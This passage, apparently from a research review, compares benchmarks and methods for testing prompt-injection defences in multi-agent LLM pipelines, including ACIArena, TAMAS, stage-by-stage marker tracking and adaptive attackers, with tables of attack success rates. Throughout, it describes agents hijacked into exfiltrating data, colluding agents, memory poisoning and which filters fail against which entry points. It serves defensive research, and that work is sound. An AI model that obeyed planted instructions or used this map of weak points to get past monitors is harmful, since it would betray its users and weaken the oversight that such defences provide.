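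Repeating the user's task cut the success rate of hijacking attacks from 79.4% to 10.0% and that of disruption attacks from 79.6% to zero, but slightly reduced benign utility. It also raised the success rate of data exfiltration attacks from 60.4% to 71.6%. An and colleagues explain that hijacking usually pulls agents away from the user's task, so a reminder brings them back. But exfiltration attacks typically present the leak as part of the task, so repeating the task makes the two seem more closely connected, and later agents pass on the combined request.

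The explanation is plausible, but An and colleagues did not test it separately, and results from the other two systems only partly support it. With the same defence, exfiltration rose from 54.0% to 60.0% in AutoGen but fell from 61.6% to 58.0% in AgentVerse. Repeating the task removed 87% of successful hijackings in MetaGPT, but only 35% in AgentVerse and 14% in AutoGen. A group that tested the defence only on MetaGPT, and only against hijacking, could have published an excellent result that misled readers about the other systems and the other attacks.

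With the AGrail defence, hijacking fell to 11.7%, but MetaGPT completed only 6.7% of its ordinary tasks. Disruption rose to 96.9%, though the defence itself may have caused some of that increase.

G-Safeguard also reduced benign utility and improved security only modestly. An and colleagues attribute this to the simplified setting it was built for, where all agents have the same role description and choose the answer by majority vote. MetaGPT's agents have different jobs and depend on each other's work, so cutting off a suspected agent can remove a necessary step.

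ACI-Sentinel, the defence that An and colleagues propose, keeps only the information needed for the user's task after each agent's step, rather than looking for suspicious text to remove. In AutoGen it cut hijacking from 92.8% to 8.1% and exfiltration from 54.0% to 0.2%. It was much less effective against disruption, which fell only from 96.4% to 82.9% in AutoGen and rose from 60.4% to 73.8% in AgentVerse. One likely reason is that a wrong intermediate answer is still relevant to the task, so a filter based on relevance would not remove it.

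The defence also lowered MetaGPT's benign utility from 57.8% to 44.4%, and An and colleagues expect it to cause more trouble in tasks that need a lot of context. Hijacking success rose again when they revised the attacks with the defence in place. They regard these failures as typical of defences that rely on a model's judgement, and suggest that safer system designs would hold up better.

The people who built the suite also built ACI-Sentinel, so its results deserve the same caution as those from any other test a group designs for its own defence. Here, though, another group can run a rival defence on the same 1,356 cases.

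### TAMAS and the value of counting refusals

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a second suite that puts more weight on tool use. It has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks across education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each field has a team of four agents with its own tools for simulating actions such as posting an article. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance.

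The suite contains six types of attack, with 50 cases of each. Direct injection and impersonation alter the user's own request, while indirect injection corrupts an observation that an agent receives, such as a tool's output. In the remaining cases, the attacker rewrites the role descriptions of one or more agents so that they return false or useless results, conspire, or contradict each other. Kavathekar and colleagues ran the suite on ten models and five arrangements of agents, three from the AutoGen framework and two from the CrewAI framework, though not every model ran on CrewAI.

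The suite's main contribution to the CAMEL problem is its scoring. It sorts attacked runs into four outcomes instead of two:

1. The system refuses at once.
2. It starts and then refuses.
3. It never refuses, but the attack fails.
4. The attack succeeds.

Indirect injection succeeded in 8% of cases against GPT-4o in Magentic-One, an AutoGen arrangement with a central orchestrator. The simplest prevention rate, which counts every failed attack as prevented, would be 92%, but the system refused in only 2% of cases. In the other 90%, the attack failed without a refusal, for example because the agents coordinated badly or never called the harmful tool. Some of these agents may have ignored the injection and continued with the user's task, so the 90% figure does not prove that they tried to obey. Open refusals still account for almost none of the low success rate.

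The arrangement of the agents affected the success rate here too. With the same model and the same 50 attacks, the rate rose from 8% to 50% when the agents took turns in a fixed order, and was 38% when each agent chose the next.

Kavathekar and colleagues combine the four outcomes into a safety score. If r₁ to r₄ are the percentages of runs with each outcome, in the order above, the score for one type of attack is

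r₁ + 0.5r₂ − 0.5r₃ − r₄

They rescale the scores for each attack type so that the lowest result in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100, then average over the six types. They combine this average, S, with P, the percentage of necessary tools that the system calls during harmless tasks:

combined score = 2SP / (S + P)

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a low result if either number is low, so a safe but useless system can't score well. GPT-4o in Magentic-One had a safety score of 36.5 and called 79% of the necessary tools, for a combined score of 50. Llama 3.1 8B scored 20 in one AutoGen arrangement and 81 in a CrewAI arrangement, where Kavathekar and colleagues report that it refused more often.

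The rescaling is awkward for a shared test suite. A new system that did better or worse than all the existing ones would change the range, which would change the other systems' scores even though their behaviour had stayed the same. The four percentages do not depend on which other systems are tested, so they are better for comparing results across studies.

TAMAS also shows how much the definition of success can affect results within one suite. It counts an attack by two colluding agents as successful only if both call the harmful tool they were given. Kavathekar and colleagues report that with GPT-4o in the fixed rotation, both agents did so in 6% of cases and at least one did in 48%.

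### Objections and replies

Both suites used models that are now old. ACIArena's results come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and TAMAS's come from models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An and colleagues say that the cost of running so many cases kept them from testing more advanced models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They designed their suite so that others can add models, systems, attacks and defences. Newer models can therefore be tested with it, but its published percentages are weak evidence about a pipeline built today.

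There is some evidence that the broader finding about defences also holds for newer models. Hagag and colleagues tested four defences on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set of coding tests, a monitor that checked each action cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%, but the rate for two colluding agents stayed at 30%. None of the four defences worked against every type of attack tested. The attacks differ from ACIArena's, but the results support the same warning that a defence that works against one threat may not work against another.

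A second objection is that shared suites use fixed attacks, while a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. Hagag and colleagues concede that their fixed attacks probably make some defences look better than they are. They reply, as An and colleagues do, that researchers can add new attacks to the framework. But if two groups add different attacks, they are no longer running the same test. A shared suite would need numbered versions, or a fixed core of attacks that everyone runs and reports alongside any additions.

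Critics also question how realistic the tasks are. ACIArena's systems solve mathematics problems, answer science and medical questions and write code. Few companies would build a pipeline of agents to answer exam questions, and nothing in the suite closely resembles the library's pipeline. TAMAS is nearer to office work, but its tools only simulate actions. Yang and colleagues find the same limitation across the field. Many of the 44 evaluations use synthetic tasks with roles set in advance, and 42 keep the same agents throughout, so they cannot show what happens when an unknown agent from another organisation joins.

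An and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that checkable answers let researchers attribute a failure to the attack. More realistic tests also have drawbacks. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, points out that tests on the live web are closest to practice but cannot be reproduced, and that poisoning a commercial product from end to end would affect real users. Hagag and colleagues compromise by having their agents work on real open-source code, in a browser or on a desktop, inside sealed environments that other researchers can run again. Their tasks are more realistic, but the problem of unknown agents remains.

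The number of shared suites is a further difficulty. ACIArena and TAMAS each describe themselves as the first of their kind, and ORBIT and PIArena also offer common platforms. Both ACIArena and TAMAS report results for "AutoGen", but in ACIArena this is a pair of agents solving problems, while in TAMAS it is a team of four specialists with tools. Comparing the two sets of figures would repeat the mistake that shared suites are meant to prevent. Yang and colleagues credit ACIArena with documented interfaces for new systems, attacks, defences and scoring, but find that its formats differ from those of other suites, so moving a component between them takes extra software.

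*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* proposes a less demanding form of standardisation, with common metrics, minimum reporting standards and a deliberately varied choice of suites. Varying the suites would preserve some protection against defences that work only on one familiar set of cases. Yang and colleagues likewise ask testers to state what counts as a success, whether they count it per agent, per message or per run, and which model, settings and version of the judge they used. Researchers could follow these rules on a home-made pipeline, and readers could then see why the results were still not directly comparable with everyone else's.

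## The case for measuring at every handoff

ACIArena and many other suites score an attack by its final result. Even when everyone uses the same attacks and the same judge, a pipeline's owner cannot tell from a final score where an attack stopped. Some researchers therefore want testers to look for the attacker's text at each handoff and report how much of it gets through.

### Different reasons for a rate of zero

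Suppose 100 attacks on the library pipeline all fail. The summariser may have dropped the planted request every time, so the sender never received it and its response remains untested. Or the summariser may have copied the request into every note, and the sender refused it every time. The attack success rate is 0% in both cases, but the owner should respond differently to each. If the summariser provides all the protection, replacing it with a cheaper model could expose the sender to every attack. If the sender provides it, the summariser needs repair, and any new agent that reads the notes will need its own protection.

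Wang argues for measuring at every stage because attacks with the same success rate can fail for different reasons, as one set of tests in *Kill-Chain Canaries* shows. In each test, two agents running the same model handled a PDF with an instruction added to it. Every pair had an attack success rate of 0% over three runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first agent read the instruction but left it out of its summary. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction reached the second agent, which did not act on it. With GPT-5-mini, the first agent never opened the PDF, so the pair could not do its ordinary task either.

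An attack can also fail because the task it sets is too hard for the agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) finds this problem in WASP, a suite of 168 attacked tasks for agents that browse the web. In some tasks, the planted text appears only after the agent clicks a link, so an agent may seem to resist an attack that it never read. The paper adds an easier goal, which the agent reaches just by following a link.

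To avoid mistaking inability for defence, *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each attack with a harmless task that requires the same actions on the same kind of page. It counts a failed attack as a defence only if the agent can complete the harmless task.

WASP already separated partial from complete success in 2025, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes. In *ANGLER* (2026), a more recent suite for web agents, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker reached the final goal in only 17.1%. The final rate would be the same if agents had engaged in only 17.1% of cases and the attacker had reached the goal every time.

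### Following a marker through four stages

Wang's method is to put a marker, a random string unique to the attack, inside the planted text. Software then searches everything that the agents' tools receive and return for that string, and records the furthest of four stages that it reaches:

1. **Exposed:** the marker appears in something that a tool returns to an agent.
2. **Persisted:** the first agent writes the marker to shared memory.
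3. **Relayed:** the second agent reads the marker from memory.
4. **Executed:** the marker appears in an outgoing action, such as an email.

The study has 950 runs. The first 764 used text and consisted of 428 attacks without a defence, 80 attacks with one and 256 ordinary runs for comparison. The rest tested other entry points, including PDFs and audio. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which are now behind the leading models.

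Only one of the text tests passes through all four stages. In that test, the first agent reads a poisoned web page and saves a summary, and the second works from that summary. The table shows the number of runs in which the marker reached each stage.

| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
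| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column alone would rank the models in the same order. The other columns show that the whole difference between the models arose when the first agent wrote its summary. The attack succeeded in all 19 runs in which the marker reached the second agent, so no attack in this test failed because the second agent refused.

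### Multiplying the survival rates

An attack has to survive every stage, so its overall success rate is a product:

P(executed) = P(exposed) × P(persisted | exposed) × P(relayed | persisted) × P(executed | relayed)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first counts only the attacks that survived the stage before. For GPT-5-mini, the product is

20/20 × 3/20 × 3/3 × 3/3 = 15%

Multiplying the shares of all runs that reached each stage counts the same loss three times and gives the wrong result of 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3%.

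Suppose that the library's owner runs 200 attacks. The planted request reaches the reader in all 200, the summariser keeps it in 80, the sender reads all 80 of those notes, and it writes to the stranger in 20 cases. The attack success rate is

1 × 0.40 × 1 × 0.25 = 10%

The owner could halve this rate to 5% by getting the summariser to keep the request half as often, or by getting the sender to obey it half as often. But if an attacker finds a way to write directly to the stored notes, bypassing the summariser, 25% of those attacks would succeed if the owner had repaired the summariser, and 12.5% if the owner had repaired the sender. Repairing the summariser, however, protects every agent that reads the notes.

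Wu and colleagues apply the same conditional logic inside a single web agent. They divide its work into interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning and acting, and at each stage they leave out attacks that an earlier stage stopped. They also change individual parts of the agents' software to see what helps. Against attacks from web pages, the results support filtering what the agent perceives and tying its plans to the user's goal. Against malicious requests from users, they support interpreting the user's intent more closely and reasoning about risk. A developer could not have determined which stage to work on from a final success rate.

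The product also shows what a test has left unmeasured. In the 40 Claude runs, no marker reached the second agent, so the last factor is zero divided by zero. Those runs cannot show what Claude would do with a poisoned summary written by another model. Wang tested this by mixing models in the PDF pipeline and running each pair three times.

| First agent (writes the summary) | Second agent (acts on it) | Persisted | Executed |
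|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Wang concludes that Claude filters planted text when writing to memory but not when reading from it. The advice is to put a carefully tested model wherever agents write to shared memory, and to report the share of attacks removed at that point.

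The evidence for the claim about writing to memory is fairly good, since Claude also kept the marker out of memory in all nine PDF runs where it had both roles. The claim about reading from memory rests on three runs, and the attack succeeded in two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 94%. This claim also conflicts with another of Wang's tests, in which the two Claude models read a poisoned record from memory in 40 runs and never carried out the attack. Claude may have reacted to GPT-4o-mini's wording of the summary rather than to the text coming from memory.

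Wording may also explain a result for GPT-4o-mini. As the second agent, it acted on the visible PDF instruction in all three runs when DeepSeek had written the summary, but never when it had written the summary itself, although the marker reached it in both cases. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it and made it less explicit. If so, the last factor in the product depends on which agent came before, and a tester could not predict how a new pipeline would behave by measuring each agent separately and multiplying the results.

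### Results by entry point

Wang's text tests used four scenarios. With no defence in place, the same model could look safe in one scenario and unable to resist attacks in another.

| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
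| Web page, relayed to a second agent | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Attack that first asks for more privileges | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row is probably uninformative. Wang attributes the low rates to an attack that was too obvious, not to any special resistance.

Every attack on DeepSeek through stored memory failed, and every attack through a tool result succeeded. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% intervals are roughly 0% to 14% for stored memory and 68% to 100% for tool results, and the stored-memory result held in three batches of runs over 17 days. A tester who tried only one of these entry points would have called DeepSeek either perfectly safe or completely unsafe. The overall attack success rate of 25% is not a much better summary, because it depends on how many runs Wang gave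 to each scenario.

Wang tentatively suggests that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored records. The relay test makes this doubtful, because the second DeepSeek agent read the planted text from shared memory and the attack still succeeded in all eight runs. DeepSeek may respond differently to a summary that another agent has just written than to an older record, or the two texts may have been worded differently. The stage records show where DeepSeek's behaviour changed, but they don't identify the cause.

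Newer models' vulnerability also depends on where the attack enters. *ANGLER* tested four types of attack placed in the web environment, such as pop-ups. Agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of the attacks of any one type, and agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Direct prompt injection still succeeded about a third of the time against both.

### Defences in the wrong place

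Wang tested three defences, separately and together, on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek:

- A write filter scans what agents save to memory for suspicious keywords.
- A detector uses a second language model to inspect the requests that an agent sends to its tools.
- Spotlighting wraps outside text in delimiters, so that the agent can recognise it as a document.

Every attack through a tool result or the web-page relay succeeded, whichever defence was in place, with eight runs in each group. Spotlighting also cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 63% to 50%.

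Wang argues that the defences failed because each guarded a different point from the one where the attack came in. The detector inspects outgoing requests, but the planted text was in incoming results. The write filter checks what agents save during a session, but in the stored-memory scenario the poisoned record predated the session. Spotlighting is meant for documents, but the attack arrived as the output of a tool. The attacker did not have to study or adapt to any of these defences to get past them.

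This account fits the detector best. The detector made no difference to the PDF attacks either, which also arrive as incoming text. It is less clear whether the account fits spotlighting and the write filter. Wang describes spotlighting as wrapping tool results, which is where the planted text was. In the relay test, the first agent saved the planted text to memory, where the write filter should have had a chance to catch it. The same filter stopped all 12 PDF attacks on which Wang tested it, including six against DeepSeek, which had obeyed every such attack without a defence. The filter looks for keywords, so the results may differ because the attacks used different words.

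Wang's general advice is to list every channel through which outside text can enter and test a defence on each. That advice doesn't depend on this explanation, but the results do not establish that the entry point alone decided whether a defence worked. The defences were simple approximations of published methods, so their failure is weak evidence about more developed versions. In the abstract of the April 2026 version, Wang claims only that all four defence conditions fail for at least one entry point, which is consistent with the write filter's success on PDFs.

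### The Propagation Vulnerability Index

An and colleagues take a different approach to measuring spread in ACIArena. They corrupt one agent at a time, record how often the attack reaches the final response, and give more weight to agents that are further from the end. If Lᵢ is the shortest distance from agent i to the final response, and ASRᵢ is the attack success rate when agent i is the corrupted one, then

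PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / Σ Lⱼ) × ASRᵢ

The sum in the brackets is the total distance for all the agents, so the weights add up to one. A high index means that corruption tends to travel far.

Counting the sender's own step, the reader in the library pipeline is three steps from the final response, the summariser is two and the sender is one. The distances add up to six, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Suppose two versions of the pipeline give these success rates.

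| Corrupted agent | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 3/6 | 20% | 90% |
| Summariser | 2/6 | 40% | 40% |
| Sender | 1/6 | 90% | 20% |
| Simple average | | 50% | 50% |
| PVI | | 38% | 62% |

The simple average is the same for both versions, but in version B an attacker who corrupts the reader usually gets through two more agents, and the index reflects this.

An and colleagues used the index to distinguish systems that resist attacks from systems that contain them. AgentVerse, whose critic exchanges many messages with the other agents, had fairly low attack success rates but often failed to limit the spread. Their results for individual agents are at least as useful to a designer. In CAMEL running GPT-4o, the most dangerous agent to corrupt was the critic for hijacking, the task specifier for disruption and the assistant for exfiltration, so there was no obvious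 single agent to protect.

The index combines final success rates from attacks that start in different places, without inspecting the messages between steps, so despite its name it does not measure what happens at handoffs. If corrupting the reader rarely works, the index cannot show whether the summariser dropped the text or the sender ignored it. Like the success rates it combines, the index will be low when a pipeline can't carry out instructions.

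### What a marker can miss

A marker shows that a string survived, but an altered meaning can survive even when the string doesn't. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls a related problem "semantic laundering" and illustrates it with a note about a bug fix in Project Titan, which is covered by a confidentiality agreement. One rewrite replaces the project's name with "flagship project", and the next says only that login security has improved. A system that tracks the word "Titan" loses track of the note at the first rewrite, although a reader at the company could still tell which project the note was about.

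Wang describes Claude's summaries as free of the attack, but the published rates are based on whether a marker, a meaningless random string, appears at each stage, including the last. A summariser has good reason to leave out such a string, and it could do so while keeping the instruction around it. If an agent then sent a report to the attacker's address without the marker, the run would count as a failed attack. Also checking each email's recipient would catch this, but it would not help with a planted false claim, which agents can reword at every step.

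The opposite error is also possible, because an agent that quotes the marker while explaining its refusal would count as compromised. Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such case, but the table by scenario lists 49 successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by instructing their judge that planted text must influence what the agent does, and that noticing or quoting it is not enough.

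Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to track influence directly in *Ghost in the Agent*. Their program compares meanings as well as exact words, and it records where stored text came from so that it can follow an attack across sessions. Some attacks leave no text in the final action, such as a poisoned search result that changes which tool an agent chooses. For these, the program replaces the suspect text with neutral content and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action. On 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the paths it reported were real. Cai and colleagues wrote those scenarios themselves, and the method needs a full log of each run, including the model's intermediate reasoning. A marker is much simpler to add and gives the same result every time, so it is a sensible first check if the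 tester also examines what the agents did.

Stage records are also more useful for explaining an attack afterwards than for stopping it. Wang traced all 22 compromised runs to the right source by matching words in outgoing messages to earlier tool results. A program trained to recognise attacks in progress did no better than chance on scenarios outside its training data. Even an accurate detector would have had little time to intervene, because GPT-4o-mini typically carried out the planted instruction one step after reading it.

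The study's scenario table lists fewer runs than the stated totals for three of the five models: 56 of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, 128 of 136 for GPT-5-mini and 80 of 84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the listed runs give a success rate of 50%, but the published rate is 53%, which is only possible if all four unlisted attacks succeeded. The April 2026 abstract still gives 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 0 of 164 for the two Claude models, though the table includes only 160 of those Claude runs.

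These gaps are too small to change the contrast between the models in the stage table. A more serious limit is that every run used the same kind of task: summarising a document and emailing the result. A summariser can safely drop any instruction it finds in a document, but an agent that passes a planner's instructions to workers must keep the legitimate ones, so deciding which to remove is much harder.

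## The case for testing with adaptive attackers

Stage records show where an attack stopped, but not whether a reworded version would have stopped there. The shared suites and Wang's tests rely mostly on static attacks, which researchers write in advance and run unchanged against every system. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can revise it and try again. Many security researchers therefore consider a defence effective only if it withstands adaptive attacks, which change in response to how the defended system behaves.

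The attacker in the library example could adapt without any special access. They plant a request in the supplier's page and wait for a copy of the note to reach their address. If nothing arrives, they reword the request and wait for the pipeline's next run. A 0% success rate against the first wording shows only that the library's agents resisted that wording.

### What fixed attacks leave out

Static attacks are also public, so a defence can do well by recognising them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that a filter may detect superficial features of the test attacks without any general way to identify malicious text.

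Image classifiers had the same problem. Many published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err, failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. A reported adaptive test is therefore not enough to show that a defence works, because its designers may not have attacked it hard enough.

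### Early results on language models

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), describes an adaptive test of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was one of those that had best resisted AgentDojo's own attacks. In AgentDojo's office workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from the institute and its British counterpart then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

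Because the scoring tasks were held back, the attackers could not have fitted their text to those particular requests. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. But NIST does not say how many attempts it took to develop them, so readers cannot tell how much effort the 81% success rate required.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers eventually succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the static attack used for comparison succeeded in none.

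According to Ma and colleagues, these attackers knew exactly how each defence worked and had ample computing power. The feedback they received could include a defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. The result shows that determined experts can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would. All 12 defences rely on prompts, training or filters, so the study leaves open whether limiting an agent's actions would work better.

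NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a less controlled version of the same test, a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising given the number of attempts, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test suite built from attacks on older or weaker models may therefore provide very little information about a strong model's robustness.

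### A ranking that reversed

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *BrowseSafe++* that adaptation raises attack success rates more for some models than for others, so static attacks may be unreliable for choosing between models. They collected malicious instructions mostly from live websites and tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original text was tried first. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it using a record of what the agent had done and which parts of the goal remained unmet, with up to 64 attempts per task in total.

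| Model | Original attack | Revised: goals that change something in an application | Revised: goals that change only the answer | Revised: all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
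| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The last three columns give the results after up to 64 attempts, first for each type of goal and then for all goals together. The original attacks succeeded on 5 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 21 against Sonnet 5, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A buyer who saw only those figures would have chosen GPT-5.5. The revised attacks succeeded on 668 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 314 against Sonnet 5. The ranking changed even more clearly for Kimi K2, which tied for second safest against the original attacks and came last against the revised ones.

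Some of the rise may come from extra tries rather than better attacks, because an agent can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Repeating the original text 64 times would show how much. Whatever the amount, the static ranking would be no better a guide, because a real attacker benefits from both extra tries and better attacks.

Against Sonnet 5, attacks meant to change only what the agent told the user succeeded about five times as often as attacks meant to change something in an application. For the owner of a pipeline that sends emails or makes payments, the 7.90% matters more than the 30.66%. But a false answer can also do damage, because the next agent in the pipeline may act on it.

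### An attacker who sees only the successes

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information than a record of the agent's run, which few real attackers may be able to read. It was not told which defence was in place or what the user had asked for. For each version of the attack, it received only the number of test cases that had succeeded, which a real thief could find by counting the payments that arrive. It had six rounds to revise the attack.

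They tested ten defences on 389 AgentDojo cases. These are the results for seven conditions with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
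| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, while DRIFT, Progent and ROPE limit what the agent may do. PIGuard appears to stop all static attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeed 28.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% with no defence, a reduction of only 47%.

The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the static one. This is possible because Ma and colleagues required adaptive attackers to write a new text instead of reusing the static one, so that they could measure what revision added. A real attacker would use whichever version worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide to the danger.

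The same attacker succeeded less often against newer models. With PIGuard in place, its success rate was 10.5% against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5, while static attacks had a success rate of zero against all three. The static and adaptive results for Haiku are close, but the adaptive attacker succeeded only 1.8% of the time without any defence, so PIGuard had few successful attacks to prevent. Chen and colleagues' attacker, which had more feedback and a larger budget, succeeded against Haiku 78.81% of the time on a different set of tasks.

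Success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details. The rate was 54.2% where the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, though this group had only 24 cases. Later agents in a pipeline often work this way, because they take their instructions from the previous agent's output. This gives some reason to expect filters to do worse there, but Ma and colleagues did not test it.

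A third comparison needs more caution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack, in which the attacker could watch the agent's behaviour and revise. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40, which He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, some of the 20-point gap reflects the choice of cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a subset chosen in the same way, the gap was 11.5 points.

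### Skill and budget as part of the rate

An adaptive success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence, as Google DeepMind's results for its own models show. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The attacker saw the agent's actions and a score for each attempt, but not the agent's private reasoning. It could make at most 320 queries, each testing a candidate attack on the agent.

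The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent resisted every attempt. In the first four result columns, the attackers are different Gemini models, each limited to 150 queries. In the last column, the attacker is the strongest one, Gemini 4 Argon, with the full budget.

| Agent under attack | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4 Argon | 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
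| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A tester who used only one of the three weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. Against the strongest attacker, it resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries and 66% at the full budget, so roughly doubling the number of queries raised the number of successful attacks from 13 to 34. All of these tests were adaptive, so knowing that a test was adaptive is not enough to tell how demanding it was.

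Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the models, so the 66% does not estimate how often Google's products would resist an attack. They also chose harmless goals, so that a model could not pass just by recognising danger. Their test measures whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, and a model might resist a request to steal data more often than a request to log someone's heart rate.

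Making more attempts can also raise the success rate. In a separate experiment, NIST tried attacks with five different goals, and they succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each. With 25 attempts at each and no change to the attacks, the average rose to 80%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

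A larger budget sometimes helps only modestly. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of Ma and colleagues' attacker was 26.0% after two rounds of revision, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Extra information did not reliably help. When they gave the attacker the filter's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They found that it had optimized for getting past the filter and produced text that the agent was less likely to follow.

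Because of this variation, researchers should report the attacker's knowledge, feedback and number of attempts alongside the success rate, and name the model behind any automated attacker. Reporting success rates at several budgets is better still, because it shows whether the attacks were still improving when the test ended.

### Defences that held

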